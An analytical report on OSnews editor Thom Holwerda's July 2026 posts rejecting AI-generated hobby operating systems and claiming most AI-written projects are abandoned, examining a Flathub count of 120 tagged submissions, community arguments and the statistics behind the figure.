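# OSnews's July 2026 claims about AI-generated software projects and operating systems

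## What OSnews published in July 2026

OSnews is a technology news site, online since 1997, with a special interest in operating systems, the software that runs a computer's hardware and that all its other programs depend on. In July 2026 its managing editor, Thom Holwerda, published two short posts about software written by AI models. On 1 July, in *OSNews statement on slopcoded "operating systems"*, Holwerda (2026) announced that the site would not cover AI-written operating systems. On 7 July he reported that people abandon and delete most AI-written software projects within months.

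The second claim is much broader than its evidence. Holwerda's headline was about AI-written projects in general, but his figures came from one developer's look at 120 applications submitted to a single Linux app store, Flathub, whose reviewers had tagged them all as "AI slop". Work had stopped on 88 of them. That proportion may or may not hold for AI-written programs that nobody submitted to Flathub, or that its reviewers didn't tag.

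### Names for AI-written software

Both posts concern software made with coding agents, a practice that has only recently become common. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. If a person asks for a note-taking program, for example, the agent creates the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until something works. "Vibe coding" means describing what you want to an AI model and accepting the code with little or no reading, which people can do without being programmers. A reader commented on the OSnews post of 7 July that non-developers now have whole applications written just to see what will come out, and that some of them do not know what maintaining a program involves.

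Holwerda calls the product "slopcode". He also calls the projects "slopcoded" and, in the statement of 1 July, uses the term "sloperating systems". "Slop" is the usual insult for AI output that people produce in bulk and nobody asked for. Applying it to a whole class of software assumes that AI-written programs are bad and that their makers neglect them, and both claims need to be checked.

Some of the people who make such programs find it hard to say what counts as slop. In May 2026 the developer raspbeguy (2026) asked on the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, in *Un code généré par IA est-il obligatoirement du "AI slop" ?*, whether AI-written code is necessarily slop. raspbeguy had used the coding agent Claude Code to build a graphical front end for Terraform and OpenTofu, two tools that system administrators use to set up servers. The program worked as far as raspbeguy had tested it,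 and raspbeguy had taken care that humans could read and maintain the code. raspbeguy describes the boundary between a viable program and slop as blurred. Others cheerfully call their own programs slop. Under the 7 July post, a system administrator of almost thirty years' standing wrote of having generated "an awful lot of slop for personal use lately", and of loving it.

In this report, "AI-generated project" means a software project whose code an AI model mostly wrote. This neutral term replaces "slopcode", except where someone else is using that word. "Mostly" is imprecise, since many programmers let a model write some parts and write the rest themselves. Holwerda did not say in either post how he would classify such mixed projects.

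### The site and its editor

Holwerda became managing editor of OSnews in June 2005, at the age of 20. By May 2026 he had published more than 20,000 posts, according to OSnews' *21 years and 20000 posts later* (2026). David Adams is the publisher, and the site invites articles and news tips from readers, but its editorial voice is largely Holwerda's. According to its FAQ, OSnews focuses on operating systems but also covers development, hardware and anything else the editors find interesting.

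Besides Windows, macOS and Linux, OSnews covers systems that few other outlets write about, such as Haiku, a re-creation of the 1990s system BeOS, and Redox and Genode, two independent projects with their own ideas of how an operating system should work. It also covers hobby operating systems, which enthusiasts write for learning or pleasure. A hobby system typically has very few users and earns its author nothing, but the author can hope for attention from people who understand how hard the work was, and OSnews has many such readers.

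*Astral is a hobby operating system with X.org, Minecraft, and now Wine* (Holwerda, 2026), published on 29 June, two days before the statement, illustrates the coverage at stake. It describes a system that one enthusiast had been building for years. Astral could already run Minecraft, but its developer now wanted to play Cogmind, a game that exists only for 32-bit Windows. That required Wine, a program that lets Windows software run on other systems. An existing version of Wine for Astral was so incomplete that even Windows's plain text editor did not work properly. The developer had to finish it and also make a purely 64-bit operating system run 32-bit code. Holwerda called the result "quite impressive". Nobody needed Astral to run Cogmind, so the achievement lay in the labour and understanding that went into it. This helps to explain why the same audience might feel that a hobby system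 written by a coding agent misses the point.

Two builders have indicated that coverage matters to them. In May 2010, after readers complained that OSnews had too little news about operating systems, Holwerda replied that there was hardly any to report and that anyone who wanted more should make something for him to write about. A reader who was building a desktop system commented that it would be a year or two before there was anything "worth showing here at OSnews", treating coverage there as a standard to meet. More recently, a different site, Hackaday, featured a student's hobby system. The student, Zhang, wrote in *MooseOS is on Hackaday.com!* that few of his friends at school cared about such things, and that the article and its friendly comments motivated him a good deal. Two remarks are thin evidence about a whole community, but they suggest that being refused coverage would be a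 loss to a builder, even though it takes away neither money nor the right to publish code.

Holwerda already had a settled, negative view of AI. In the May 2026 anniversary post on OSnews, he listed it with cryptocurrency, NFTs and the metaverse among the hypes he said he had "ridiculed and ignored". An OSnews appeal for donations in December 2025 presented the site as a refuge from, among other things, "managers pushing 'AI'". Later in July 2026, Holwerda (2026) wrote in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* that he had "zero skin in this game" and could speak freely because he has no boss to please and no layoff to fear.

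That is fair as far as employers go, but it is not his whole position. In March 2024, he announced in OSnews' *Some personal news* that he was giving up translation after 14 years because the industry was collapsing, adding only "you know why". Readers who replied took him to mean automation. He then made OSnews his full-time job and later removed its advertising, so his income now comes from readers. He may therefore have lost one job to automation, and his current one depends on an audience that knows him as a critic of AI. This does not affect whether his figures are right, but it makes him an interested party, like the programmers who tell him in his comment section that the same tools have transformed their businesses.

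### The statement of 1 July

Holwerda opened the statement, which is about a hundred words long, by saying that there had recently been "a surge" of AI-generated hobby operating systems. As an editor to whom people send such projects, he is well placed to notice a surge. But he gave no number and named no examples, so readers had to take his word for its size.

Holwerda then wrote that AI-generated systems "will not be featured on OSNews and submitting them is fruitless". His reason was that, because of the nature of AI tools, these projects "effectively consist of stolen code". He ended by declaring that plagiarism, code theft and "license-washing" have no place among hobby operating systems. Anyone is free to read and reuse open-source code, but its licence usually sets conditions, such as crediting the original developers or sharing any changes on the same terms. Licence-washing means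 passing code through an AI model so that it reappears without those conditions.

Holwerda's charge of theft covers everything an AI model writes; he did not accuse any particular system of copying any particular file. An AI-generated operating system therefore cannot qualify for coverage by being good. Even if its maker understood every line and maintained it for ten years, the code would be just as stolen by Holwerda's reasoning. A reader who does not accept that AI output is stolen will find almost nothing else in the statement to justify the refusal. Holwerda did not argue there that the systems are badly made or that their makers soon lose interest.

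Holwerda's statement also contains no definition of "slopcoded" that would settle whether OSnews may cover an operating system with a handwritten kernel, the core of the system, and a network card driver written by a model. Nor did he describe any way of identifying AI-generated systems when their makers don't disclose it. He acknowledged that he "cannot guarantee nothing will ever slip through the cracks" and promised only to take "utmost care".

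The policy applies only to OSnews. Holwerda acknowledged that others were free to choose differently, though he described their choice as one of "lower standards". The policy rules out showcasing AI-generated operating systems, but OSnews can still write about AI-generated software as a subject, and Holwerda did so again within the week.

### The post of 7 July

The second post depends on how open-source projects store and track their code. A project usually keeps its code in a repository, which stores the code and the history of its changes online. Each recorded change, called a commit, has a date, so an outsider can see when anyone last worked on the project. The owner can also delete the repository, which removes both the code and its history.

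Flatpak is a format for packaging desktop applications so that the same package runs on many versions of Linux. Flathub is the main app store for Flatpak applications. Developers submit their applications as "pull requests" on the code-hosting site GitHub, and volunteers review them. The Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Flathub снял запрет на размещение приложений, разработанных с использованием AI-инструментов* (2026) that Flathub banned AI-generated applications in May 2026 and replaced the ban with a disclosure rule in October. Holwerda was writing while the ban was new, and he presented the figures as a vindication of it.

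The figures came from Evangelos Paterakis, known online as GeopJr, who develops Linux applications including Tuba and Turntable. Paterakis had gone through the repositories behind the submissions that Flathub's reviewers had tagged "AI Slop", and OSnews quoted the result: "Of the 120 unique repos, 32 were maintained and 88 were abandoned." Paterakis added that a "big portion" had vanished completely and that work on others had stopped six months earlier, right after their makers submitted them to Flathub.

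Holwerda's OSnews post changed Paterakis's finding in several small ways. Holwerda rounded 73.3% (88 of 120 applications) to 70%, which is harmless and, if anything, weakens his case. He was less careful about deletion. In the body of the post he wrote that 70% of the applications were "abandoned or outright deleted", which matches what Paterakis found, but in the headline he wrote "abandoned and deleted". For the headline to be true of most of the 120, at least 61 of the 88 repositories would have to be gone, and Paterakis gave no number for deletions in the passage that Holwerda quoted. The difference matters to anyone who might want the software, because an abandoned program whose code is still online can find a new maintainer or keep running for a while, while a deleted one usually can't unless somebody kept a copy.

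The largest change is in what the figure describes. In the body, Holwerda applied the 70% to "these applications", the ones that reviewers had tagged, but in the headline he made it a claim about most slopcode projects. The headline doesn't mention that the data came from a single app store and left out everything people build with AI for the web, phones, Windows or private use. The data also have no bearing on the operating systems that Holwerda had shut out six days earlier, because Flathub distributes desktop applications and neither post includes a count of how many AI-generated operating systems survive.

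The rest of the post mainly argues that volunteers should not have to spend time on software its own makers do not care about, and that years of AI tools have produced no visible wave of good applications. Holwerda treated the count as confirming what he already believed, writing that the results were "exactly what you'd expect". He gave no figure for how many hand-written applications their developers abandon over the same period, so it is hard to tell whether 73% is high or low. He also included no warning about the method. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a Linux news site that was nearly as pleased with the result, noted in its 17 July coverage that the method was not rigorous and that Paterakis had acknowledged this in the original blog post, "Democratizing Abandonware".

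## Three views of AI-generated projects

Open-source programmers were already arguing about AI-generated projects when Holwerda wrote his posts. Some want app stores and code hosts to reject them. Others see nothing wrong with them, even when their makers discard them after a week. A third group cares little about how the code was written and asks who will maintain it. Many people combine these views. For example, one of Holwerda's most persistent critics would accept a ban on many of the projects Holwerda objects to.

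### Reject them

The case for rejection starts from the effort that writing a program used to take. Writing a desktop application by hand can take months of spare time, so anyone who submitted one to an app store had shown some commitment to it and had learned how it worked by writing it. With a coding agent, a person can produce a similar-looking application in an afternoon without that commitment or understanding, and a reviewer can't easily tell the difference.

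Users of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, made both points about the Flathub figures in a thread that thingsiplay started. TomMasz wrote that people who weren't "really invested in creating" a program won't be invested in maintaining it. TwilightKiddy added that they lack the skill, so the project fails at the first problem the AI can't solve.

Holwerda judged the submitters more harshly. He wrote in the OSnews post of 7 July that nobody had created these applications because they wanted them to exist. In his account, a mediocre programmer gets carried away with an AI tool, ends up with barely working code that nobody can follow, and drops it for the next thrill. He quoted none of the submitters, so he was guessing at their motives from the fact that they stopped work. Paterakis was just as scathing. The title "Democratizing Abandonware" mocks the common defence that AI tools democratize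 programming, and OMG! Ubuntu gives the subtitle as "I'm not digging through this cemetery".

Holwerda objects mainly to the time reviewers spend on programs that are later abandoned: "Minimal effort for the slopcoders, maximum effort for the reviewers." Review works only if the submitter understands the problems a reviewer lists and fixes them. According to OMG! Ubuntu, Flathub's volunteers were reading code that the submitters had never read. The volunteers then had to argue with a chatbot, or with a person passing on its replies, and got confident prose instead of fixes.

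The imbalance gets worse with volume, because a submitter with an agent can produce ten more applications while the reviewer is still reading the first. Snap, another packaging format for Linux applications, has its own store. *Snap store's slop uploader returns under 8 new publisher names* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that hundreds of apps flooded that store in November 2026 before disappearing, and that they were gradually returning by 3 December. It would be unfair to judge a hobbyist who submits one app by someone who uploads hundreds, but both can now make an application with almost no effort, and a store has to deal with every submission.

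Reviewers have always had to read bad code from beginners. A commenter under the OSnews post said this is easier to put up with than AI-generated code because a beginner will probably improve with feedback and can't write very much bad code anyway. Time spent on a beginner may therefore produce a better contributor, but most of that benefit is lost when the submitter simply pastes the feedback into a chatbot.

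Another commenter, a professional developer of more than ten years, described similar trouble among colleagues, writing that using chatbots had weakened their critical thinking and left the team with a codebase full of things that people did not really understand. James Shore, whom Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, argued that the cost of maintaining software is roughly the amount of code multiplied by the cost of maintaining each piece. A team that doubles its output must therefore halve the cost per piece to keep its total maintenance cost the same. If the cost per piece doesn't change, the total doubles, and if AI-written code is also twice as hard to maintain, the total quadruples.

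Holwerda also doubts that the tools have achieved much. Their promoters say that AI does the menial work and frees programmers to improve their software. On 7 July, he asked where all the amazing new software was after years of this. OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer of the figures had the same impression. He saw note-taking apps and Pomodoro timers, which beginners were making long before AI, and music players that resembled garbled copies of the existing player Amberol. He asked where the vibe-coded Photoshop clone for Linux was.

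Holwerda (2026) had gone further in May, writing in *Twelve ways to be wrong about “AI”-assisted coding* that nobody had ever used AI to produce anything of value. One useful program is enough to refute that. His July complaint that he can see no general improvement is more modest and harder to refute with examples.

Two of Holwerda's objections would still apply even if AI-generated projects turned out to be useful and long-lived. One is the charge of theft. The other, which he wrote on 22 July, is that programming is a form of artistic expression, no different from writing, painting or composing. This second objection explains his feelings about hobby operating systems, which people make mostly for the sake of making them, but it is weaker against a script that backs up somebody's photos.

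### Accept them

Shore's arithmetic does not apply to programs that nobody intends to maintain, and some of the best arguments for AI-generated projects concern such programs. The fullest description of them came from the system administrator whose comment on the OSnews post expressed love for personal slop. These tools have no settings screens because the agent changes the code whenever the administrator wants a tool to behave differently. One sample request was for a nightly backup job that restores the service in a temporary container to check that the backup works, then emails the log.

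Another reader asked why the administrator kept these programs private. The administrator replied that the code often suited only one particular system and was not good enough to put a name on, comparing it to a messy apartment that is pleasant to live in but needs cleaning before guests arrive. The bigger reason was a lack of energy for users with different needs. After solving a problem, the administrator wanted to move on rather than deal with bug reports about things that worked fine for the administrator.

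Many of these tools would count as abandoned by the usual tests soon after they were made, but they have still done what their owners wanted, without taking up any volunteer's time. A count of app store submissions can't include them, so even a perfect count would be of little use for estimating how often AI-written programs satisfy the people who make them.

The administrator also noticed that the tools' usual workflows lead people to put code on GitHub and make releases, even when they don't intend anyone else to use it. (The administrator had the agent set up a private code server at home instead.) This is one user's impression, but it suggests that the makers of some abandoned repositories may never have thought of them as products, which is a more mundane explanation than Holwerda's.

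People who can't program have the most to gain. Alfman, a regular OSnews commenter, understood the dislike of cheap, unprofessional software but found it hard to say that software development "should only be accessible to elites". Alfman argued that free software is supposed to make tools available to everyone, so its advocates should welcome AI, provided that it respects people's rights.

A good test case from the thread is a simple full-screen text editor for Apple's original compact Macintosh computers. Sean, who runs the YouTube channel Action Retro and is not a developer, made it with Anthropic's model Claude. One viewer was excited about the editor but stopped watching when Sean revealed how he had made it. The viewer assumed that the code was poor and breached other people's licences, and wished that Sean had asked one of his many friends who are experienced programmers. A friend might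 well have written a better editor, but most people who want a small, odd program don't have such friends, and no company is going to write one for them. Another reader pointed out that the viewer gave no example of bad code in the editor.

A further commenter compared AI coding to digital photography. A roll of film held 24 or 36 exposures, so mediocre pictures were expensive. Digital cameras made each picture almost free, and people took billions of dull snapshots that hardly anyone but friends and family will ever see. Professionals benefited too, and nobody treats the snapshots as evidence against the camera. The comparison fits private tools better than app stores, because people don't usually send their snapshots to a gallery for volunteers to review, and photographs, unlike apps, don't need security updates.

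Defenders also object to the standard of comparison. Alfman wrote that most production code in C and C++ contains hidden vulnerabilities because managers won't pay developers to look for them. AI could do some of this work. Alfman linked to a June 2026 news report about an AI agent that had found 21 previously unknown security holes. That report is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody has produced anything of value with AI. CaptainN- thought that most of the software people get paid to write was already disposable. FlyingJester accepted part of this but drew the opposite conclusion, that AI output is no better than the worst code people ship in secret and there can now be far more of it. The two sides may disagree less about the quality of the code than about whether more of it is needed.

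A person who abandons an AI-generated program may lose little, since they could have another one written with little effort, but anyone else who had come to depend on it would be worse off. *The Art of Shipping Slopware* describes software development as designing, implementing and testing. A designer could once write in five minutes a description that took a programmer days or weeks to turn into code. Now the designer gives the description to a coding agent, and implementing has gone from the stage that takes the most work to the one that takes the least. Someone still has to test the result and, above all, decide what is worth making.

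Some people make things with AI to see what happens. SlopLabs, a hobby collective, is having AI write a complete operating system while its members direct the work and review the output, and says it has "no grand plan". On Lemmy, RustyNova said they had abandoned 75% of their own projects within a few months, even without AI. thingsiplay replied that RustyNova had presumably not published those on Flathub, where users expect a certain maturity. That is a fair point about where people publish their experiments, but it is not a reason to object to the experiments themselves.

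Some makers do want a public outlet. FlatFree, a catalogue of Flatpak applications founded in opposition to Flathub, welcomes AI-assisted apps, including those submitted by bots. Its founders regard any tool a person uses, whether a compiler or a coding agent, as part of that person's work. They also say that no software can reliably measure how much AI went into a project, so Flathub's reviewers were relying on suspicion to enforce their ban. Developers who credit an AI tool are refused under such a ban, but may be accepted if they don't mention it.

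This last point is serious, and it counts equally against Holwerda's policy, since he hasn't announced a way to detect AI-generated systems either. FlatFree's procedure is less convincing. An automated system checks the file that describes how to build the application, builds the application and scans it for malware. If all that succeeds, the application goes into the catalogue with no human review. The founders say they care whether software works and is useful, but a successful build and a clean scan establish neither, so users are left with much of the reviewing that volunteers would otherwise have done.

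### Judge the maintainer, not the tool

One developer in the OSnews thread makes WayHome, a free app for people trying to overcome addictions. The developer wrote that work on a feature for meetings had nearly stalled until AI tools made it possible to finish it well. The developer also said installations were growing, but gave no figures. The developer concluded, as many programmers do, that a product's success depends on its maker's motivation and dedication, whether or not the maker uses AI.

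raspbeguy, whose graphical front end for server tools appeared earlier, submitted it to Flathub on the same reasoning. At the time, Flathub's rules excluded code written mostly by AI "without any meaningful human input, review, justification or moderation". raspbeguy had reread the code and made the technical and design decisions, and so expected it to qualify. The reviewers refused it. raspbeguy would have accepted a clear ban on all AI but complained of contempt from reviewers, who seemed to assume that submitters were lying about their methods.

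raspbeguy nevertheless sympathized with them, given how many one-off projects and careless submissions they had to wade through. The developer's response was to put a large AI disclaimer on the project and try to build up a group of regular users, whose feedback would show that real people wanted it and that it could last. If nobody came, raspbeguy wrote, the reviewers would have been right. That is a more demanding test than most hand-written programs ever face.

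In *Some questions about LLMs*, a thread on Flathub's forum, another developer asked whether it made sense to reject a well-maintained application because of how its author had written it. This developer had used AI to revive a discontinued project and usually resolved users' problems within days. The case is the opposite of the usual story, in which people abandon programs made with AI.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads work on its kernel, is the best-known person to dismiss the question of tools. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that he responded to a July 2026 dispute over Sashiko, a set of code review tools, by declaring that Linux was not an anti-AI project. He told objectors to walk away or fork Linux, which means using its code to develop their own version, according to *The creator of Linux has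 firmly put his foot down* (Devine, 2026). In October the kernel's maintainers stopped requiring contributors to declare their use of AI, and Torvalds called a ban "utterly stupid", according to *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (Slashdot, 2026). *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (Linux Stans, 2026) reports that he answered critics of the change by pointing to compilers, assembler and a text editor.

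Kernel developers don't have to say which text editor they used, but they must sign off each change by name, so someone is always accountable for it. Flathub began requiring developers to disclose AI use in the same month that the kernel stopped. The difference may be due more to circumstances than to principle. Kernel maintainers work with many of the same contributors for years and can learn whom to trust, while an app store regularly receives submissions from people it doesn't know.

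Holwerda (2026) answered Torvalds with a parody, *Asbestos is a tool, just like any other*, which reprinted Torvalds's remarks with "asbestos" in place of "AI". Underneath, Holwerda wrote that he was just acting like an AI, so the false quotation is partly a joke about chatbots making things up. He presumably chose asbestos because it was useful but also harmed people who had no say in its use. Calling something a tool does not settle whether it does more harm than good, but the parody gives no evidence that AI-written code is more like asbestos than like a compiler.

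People who judge the maintainer still expect a lot from that person. A Red Hat employee who spent evenings making hardware tools with AI concluded, in *Using AI to create some hardware tools and bring back the past*, that AI speeds people up enormously but tends to fall short when it works entirely on its own. A developer argues in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that human review remains crucial. Having one agent check another only moves the difficulty, because somebody must still specify precisely what the program should do.

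Michael Harley, in *Re: Most slopcode projects are abandoned and deleted within months of release*, agreed with Holwerda that building is fun and maintaining is not. He advised caution about projects that depend on a single developer, particularly one who used coding agents. This treats AI as aggravating an older weakness, which was already known at Flathub. In November 2025, *How do we keep apps maintained on Flathub?* (Siosm, 2025) discussed how to get developers to keep their applications up to date when the vast majority of them are unpaid.

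In practice, a reviewer can't see how dedicated a developer is. One OSnews commenter, who thought the affair "more a Flathub problem than an AI one", proposed accepting only projects at least six months old and expecting updates every month. Another asked what would happen to finished programs, such as Teapot, a spreadsheet from the 1990s that has needed only minor changes in 20 years. The first replied that almost every modern application relies on other people's code, which does need regular patches. A coding agent can also produce monthly updates, which neither commenter mentioned. The age requirement is harder to get around because the submitter has to wait, but it would also delay careful developers.

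A ban on AI-written code is easier for reviewers to apply, at least until they meet a mixed case. Guillaume Denry, replying to raspbeguy, described using Google's Gemini as a kind of super search engine and often adapting pieces of its code. Another reader thought it was a grey area whether Flathub would accept that project.

### Where the views agree

Hardly anyone in these discussions defends sending unread code to volunteers and letting a chatbot answer their questions. The administrator with the private tools avoids the problem by publishing nothing. In the message that Holwerda parodied, Torvalds wanted AI tools to help maintainers and not just cause them pain. Flathub kept its restrictions on automated submissions when it dropped the ban, according to Linuxiac's *Flathub Reverses AI-Generated App Ban, Now Requires Disclosure* (2026). FlatFree accepts submissions from bots, but no volunteers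 have to review them.

Alfman provides the clearest example of agreement between the opposing sides. On 22 July Holwerda reported that members of Codeberg, a code-hosting site, had voted to ban AI-generated projects, and presented this as proof that programmers oppose AI. Alfman pointed out that the rule covered only projects consisting mostly of AI-written code and left developers free to use AI assistants. Alfman did not object to banning projects that people generate without much thought and whose code they don't understand.

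There is some agreement about throwaway programs too. cecilkorik, a harsh critic of AI on Lemmy, thought little one-off projects were fine as long as everyone understood what they were and nobody listed them where people look for real products. But cecilkorik wrote that they are so convincing that this is a problem. A hasty script written by hand is easy to recognize, while an AI-generated one can come with extensive documentation and a polished interface, including buttons that do nothing, and may fool even its author. If that is right, some people who submit bad applications believe they are offering something good, and asking them to submit only good software won't help much.

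### The questions that divide them

The remaining dispute is largely factual. Holwerda's case depends heavily on whether developers abandon AI-generated projects sooner than others. If they abandon hand-written projects just as quickly, then the Flathub figures describe hobby software in general, and RustyNova's joke is a serious objection. Whether the code lasts is a separate question, since a project can stay active while its developers constantly replace what the AI wrote. The answer matters mainly to people who expect to maintain their programs.

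It is also unclear how much useful software has resulted, if any. A few good examples refute the claim that there is none, but they aren't the wave of better software that Holwerda was asking about. For Holwerda, the charge of theft would also settle the matter by itself.

Facts only partly settle who should bear the burden of review. Flathub's volunteers bore it until they protested. Requiring a project to have a history or a group of users would shift more of it to submitters, including careful ones like raspbeguy. FlatFree leaves it to whoever installs the software.

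## The count of 120 Flathub submissions

Holwerda's claim that most AI-generated projects are soon abandoned is based entirely on Paterakis's count. Holwerda, on OSnews, and Joey Sneddon, who reported on the count for OMG! Ubuntu ten days later, both repeated the totals. Neither gave the submission dates or explained how Paterakis decided that work on a project had stopped.

### What the "AI Slop" tag meant

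In *Flathub's AI slop ban looks like it was the right call*, Sneddon (2026) explained that reviewers added the tag by hand. They used it when a submitter seemed to be replying through a chatbot or had sent in an automatically generated manifest, the file of instructions for building an application. Sneddon described these as signs that no human was really involved.

Both signs concern the submitter's behaviour, and a reviewer could spot either without opening the application's source code. Sneddon also wrote that Flathub had rejected the applications for heavy use of AI, and his list of signs ended with "etc", so reviewers probably also considered the code when it looked obviously machine-made. Still, the tag was a judgement about the whole submission, including the conversation around it, but Holwerda treated the tagged submissions as a list of AI-generated applications.

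This matters because not everybody who builds with AI also submits with AI. A developer might have an agent write an entire program, learn how it works, and then write the manifest and the replies by hand. A reviewer could easily miss that the program was AI-generated, and it would not be in the count. Conversely, somebody who wrote every line of their program but has poor English might use a chatbot to answer reviewers and end up with the tag.

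Missing the careful developers is probably the more serious error, because they are the most likely to still be working on their programs six months later. Someone who won't answer a reviewer's questions personally may not put much effort into the program either. If that is right, people abandon tagged projects more often than AI-generated projects as a whole, though nobody can tell from the count by how much.

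Some submitters did not know how much AI use Flathub allowed. In *What counts as "AI Slop"?*, a Flathub forum thread from 4 June 2026, a developer called stephan asked whether an app would count as slop if its developer had Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, check the code for mistakes before publishing. Someone replied that a Copilot review would block a submission, but that the threshold for slop was a separate matter. They added that many submissions were small, "sort-of working" apps that people, probably inexperienced, had made in a few days by relying heavily on chatbots, and that such apps might be good enough for their makers' own computers but not for Flathub.

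If this describes the typical tagged project, it was tiny, a few days old and made by a beginner. Any one of these traits would make even a program written by hand likely to be short-lived.

### From submissions to repositories

Paterakis counted 120 "unique repos", so repeated submissions of the same project count once. There may have been more than 120 tagged pull requests, because a submitter may open another one for the same application after a reviewer closes the first.

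The count of 120 does not adjust for people who submit several applications, which is easy to do with a coding agent. If one person made ten of the applications and lost interest in all of them at once, then ten of the abandoned projects come from a single decision. Neither Holwerda nor Sneddon reported how many people submitted the 120 applications.

The next step was to decide which projects were still active. Sneddon described the 88 as no longer under active development and the 32 as still showing "signs of life", which sounds like a low bar that a single recent commit might have met. Paterakis may have judged by the date of the last commit, by whether the developer answered bug reports, or by a general impression. A rule such as a full year without commits would not have worked, because some of the projects were only about half a year old.

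With a shorter limit, a paused project can look abandoned, such as one that a student drops during exams and picks up again in the summer. A finished program can look abandoned too. One developer who commented on the OSnews post looked through a personal collection of repositories and found at least two that really were abandoned, but half the repositories looked unmaintained "simply because there is nothing to do". Sneddon mentions Pomodoro timers and note-taking tools as typical AI output, and a person could reasonably finish applications of that kind.

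Even a finished Linux application needs attention eventually. A Flatpak application depends on a runtime, a shared set of software libraries, and runtime publishers keep replacing old versions with new ones. In November 2025, Siosm took up a discussion about how to push Flathub's developers to move to the latest runtimes. But a simple timer can still work perfectly well after six months without changes.

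A majority of 120 is at least 61, so 28 of the 88 projects counted as abandoned, nearly a third, would have to be finished or paused for the claim that developers had abandoned most of the tagged projects to be false. An error that large seems unlikely, since Paterakis found that a "big portion" had vanished completely. There may also be errors in the other direction, if some of the other 32 had shown only a trivial sign of activity.

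Some of the missing repositories may be private rather than deleted, since GitHub shows outsiders the same "not found" page in both cases. The system administrator who loves personal slop keeps such tools on a private server at home, and a developer refused by Flathub could likewise have kept a program for private use. Other users can't get the code either way, but the missing repositories are weaker evidence for Holwerda's view that not even the makers cared about these programs.

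### The arithmetic

The 88 abandoned projects are 73.3% of the 120, which OpenNET (2026) rounded to 73% on 8 July.

A group of 120 is small enough for luck to matter. If these projects came from a longer stream of similar submissions, each with the same chance of ending up abandoned, another batch of 120 would probably not contain exactly 88 abandoned projects. The 95% Wilson interval, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 64.8% to 80.4%.

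The range contains the underlying rates for which a result of 88 would be within ordinary variation, usually taken as 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average. If the underlying rate were 64.8%, a batch of 120 would contain about 78 abandoned projects on average, and 88 would be 1.96 standard deviations above that. If the rate were 80.4%, the average would be between 96 and 97, and 88 would be just as far below it. Even the bottom of the range is well above half, so luck alone can't explain why most of the tagged projects were abandoned.

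This calculation assumes that the 120 outcomes are independent, and they may not be. If each maker had submitted two applications and always kept both or dropped both, there would be only 60 separate decisions, 44 of them to stop. The interval would then widen to about 61% to 83%, which is still a clear majority.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for how reviewers picked the submissions they tagged. With ten times as many repositories and the same proportion abandoned, it would narrow to about 71% to 76%, but the count would still leave out the careful developers whom reviewers never tagged and everybody who never submitted anything to Flathub. If Paterakis checked every repository that reviewers had tagged, there was no sampling, so 73.3% is the proportion for that group on the day of the count, and the interval is relevant only to guesses about similar submissions in future.

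### The dates of the submissions

Paterakis wrote that work on some of the projects had stopped six months earlier, right after their makers submitted them. Holwerda quoted this on 7 July, so at least some of the 120 must have reached Flathub around the start of 2026, several months before the ban in late May. Flathub must have refused those under its older, looser rule against mostly AI-written code without meaningful human input. raspbeguy complained about a refusal under that rule on 11 May. Linux Stans' *Flathub Draws a Hard Line on AI* describes the old rule as flexible and presents the ban as a response to its failure.

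Sneddon introduced the figures as new data on the ban and wrote of "whatever might have been swept up" in it, but the ban can't have affected an application whose developer had already given up in January. Developers may have submitted some of the 120 in June, but they would have had less than six weeks to abandon them by 7 July, so those submissions can't account for the projects that had been abandoned for half a year.

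The ban may also have changed what the tag covered. According to GamingOnLinux's *Flathub moves to ban nearly all apps and submissions* (2026), the new rule excluded applications with "AI-generated or AI-assisted code, documentation, or other content". That includes a program written by hand but documented with a chatbot. If reviewers began to tag such submissions too, the later tagged projects were of a different and probably sturdier kind. Paterakis's count is better evidence of what was submitted before the ban than of what the ban has kept out since.

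The percentage also depends on the ages of the projects, because one submitted in January had six months in which to be abandoned and one submitted in May had only two. Suppose that 60 of the 120 dated from January and 60 from May. If 54 of the 88 abandoned projects were from January and 34 from May, developers would still be abandoning projects, and the total would probably be well above 73% if somebody repeated the count at Christmas. If 44 were from each month, the developers who gave up would have done so almost at once, and the rest would probably continue. Paterakis's remark that work stopped right after submission fits early quitting better, but it applied only to some of the projects. The dates of each submission and each last commit would show whether developers quit early or gradually.

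### From tagged submissions to "most slopcode projects"

All the projects in the count involved AI, and Flathub had rejected all of them. Sneddon mentions the rejections but doesn't consider that they might have contributed to some developers abandoning their projects. Many Linux users look for applications on Flathub, so a developer it rejects loses most of the likely audience, along with the bug reports and thanks that keep hobbyists going. A developer who stopped work right after submitting may have already been bored and submitted the program as a last step, as Holwerda believes, or may have given up because of the rejection.

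Commit dates in the repositories could help separate these explanations. If the last commit came before the reviewer's first reply, the refusal didn't cause the developer to stop. If commits continued during the review and ended on the day the reviewer closed the pull request, it probably did. Another test would be to check the AI-generated applications already in the store, which were allowed to stay because the ban was not retroactive. If their developers also stopped within months, refusal would be a poor explanation for the 88. Refusal doesn't end every project. After Flathub refused raspbeguy's graphical front end, it still had a list of planned features, and raspbeguy was looking for ways to win users without the store.

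Sneddon also thought the count disproved the idea that users who wanted AI-made applications would rush to other formats and app stores to get them. The count is only indirect evidence for this, because it covers what developers did and not what users installed. If developers have stopped work on most of the refused applications, users have less reason to look for them elsewhere. But a developer can move a finished program to another store without new commits, and Sneddon gave no download figures.

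The most serious problem for Holwerda's headline is that the count has no comparison group. RustyNova's figure of 75% for projects abandoned without any AI was a joke about one person's habits, and thingsiplay gave a fair reply to it. But Sneddon conceded the general point, writing that open source has always had many abandoned solo hobby projects and that in nearly 16 years of covering new Linux software he had often seen exciting releases neglected before the year was out. One OSnews commenter complained that nobody was patching several "fan" applications already on Flathub, which were thin wrappers around other people's programs.

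A useful comparison group would be small, new applications written by hand and submitted to Flathub in the same months. Ideally it would include some that Flathub refused for other reasons, so that both groups had faced the same setback. The sample would need to be fairly large. If developers had abandoned 78 of 120 such applications (65%), the gap of ten projects between the two groups could easily be due to chance. If they had abandoned 72 (60%), the gap would be just large enough for most statisticians to take seriously. Older or larger projects would not be a suitable comparison, because they have already survived the period in which people lose interest.

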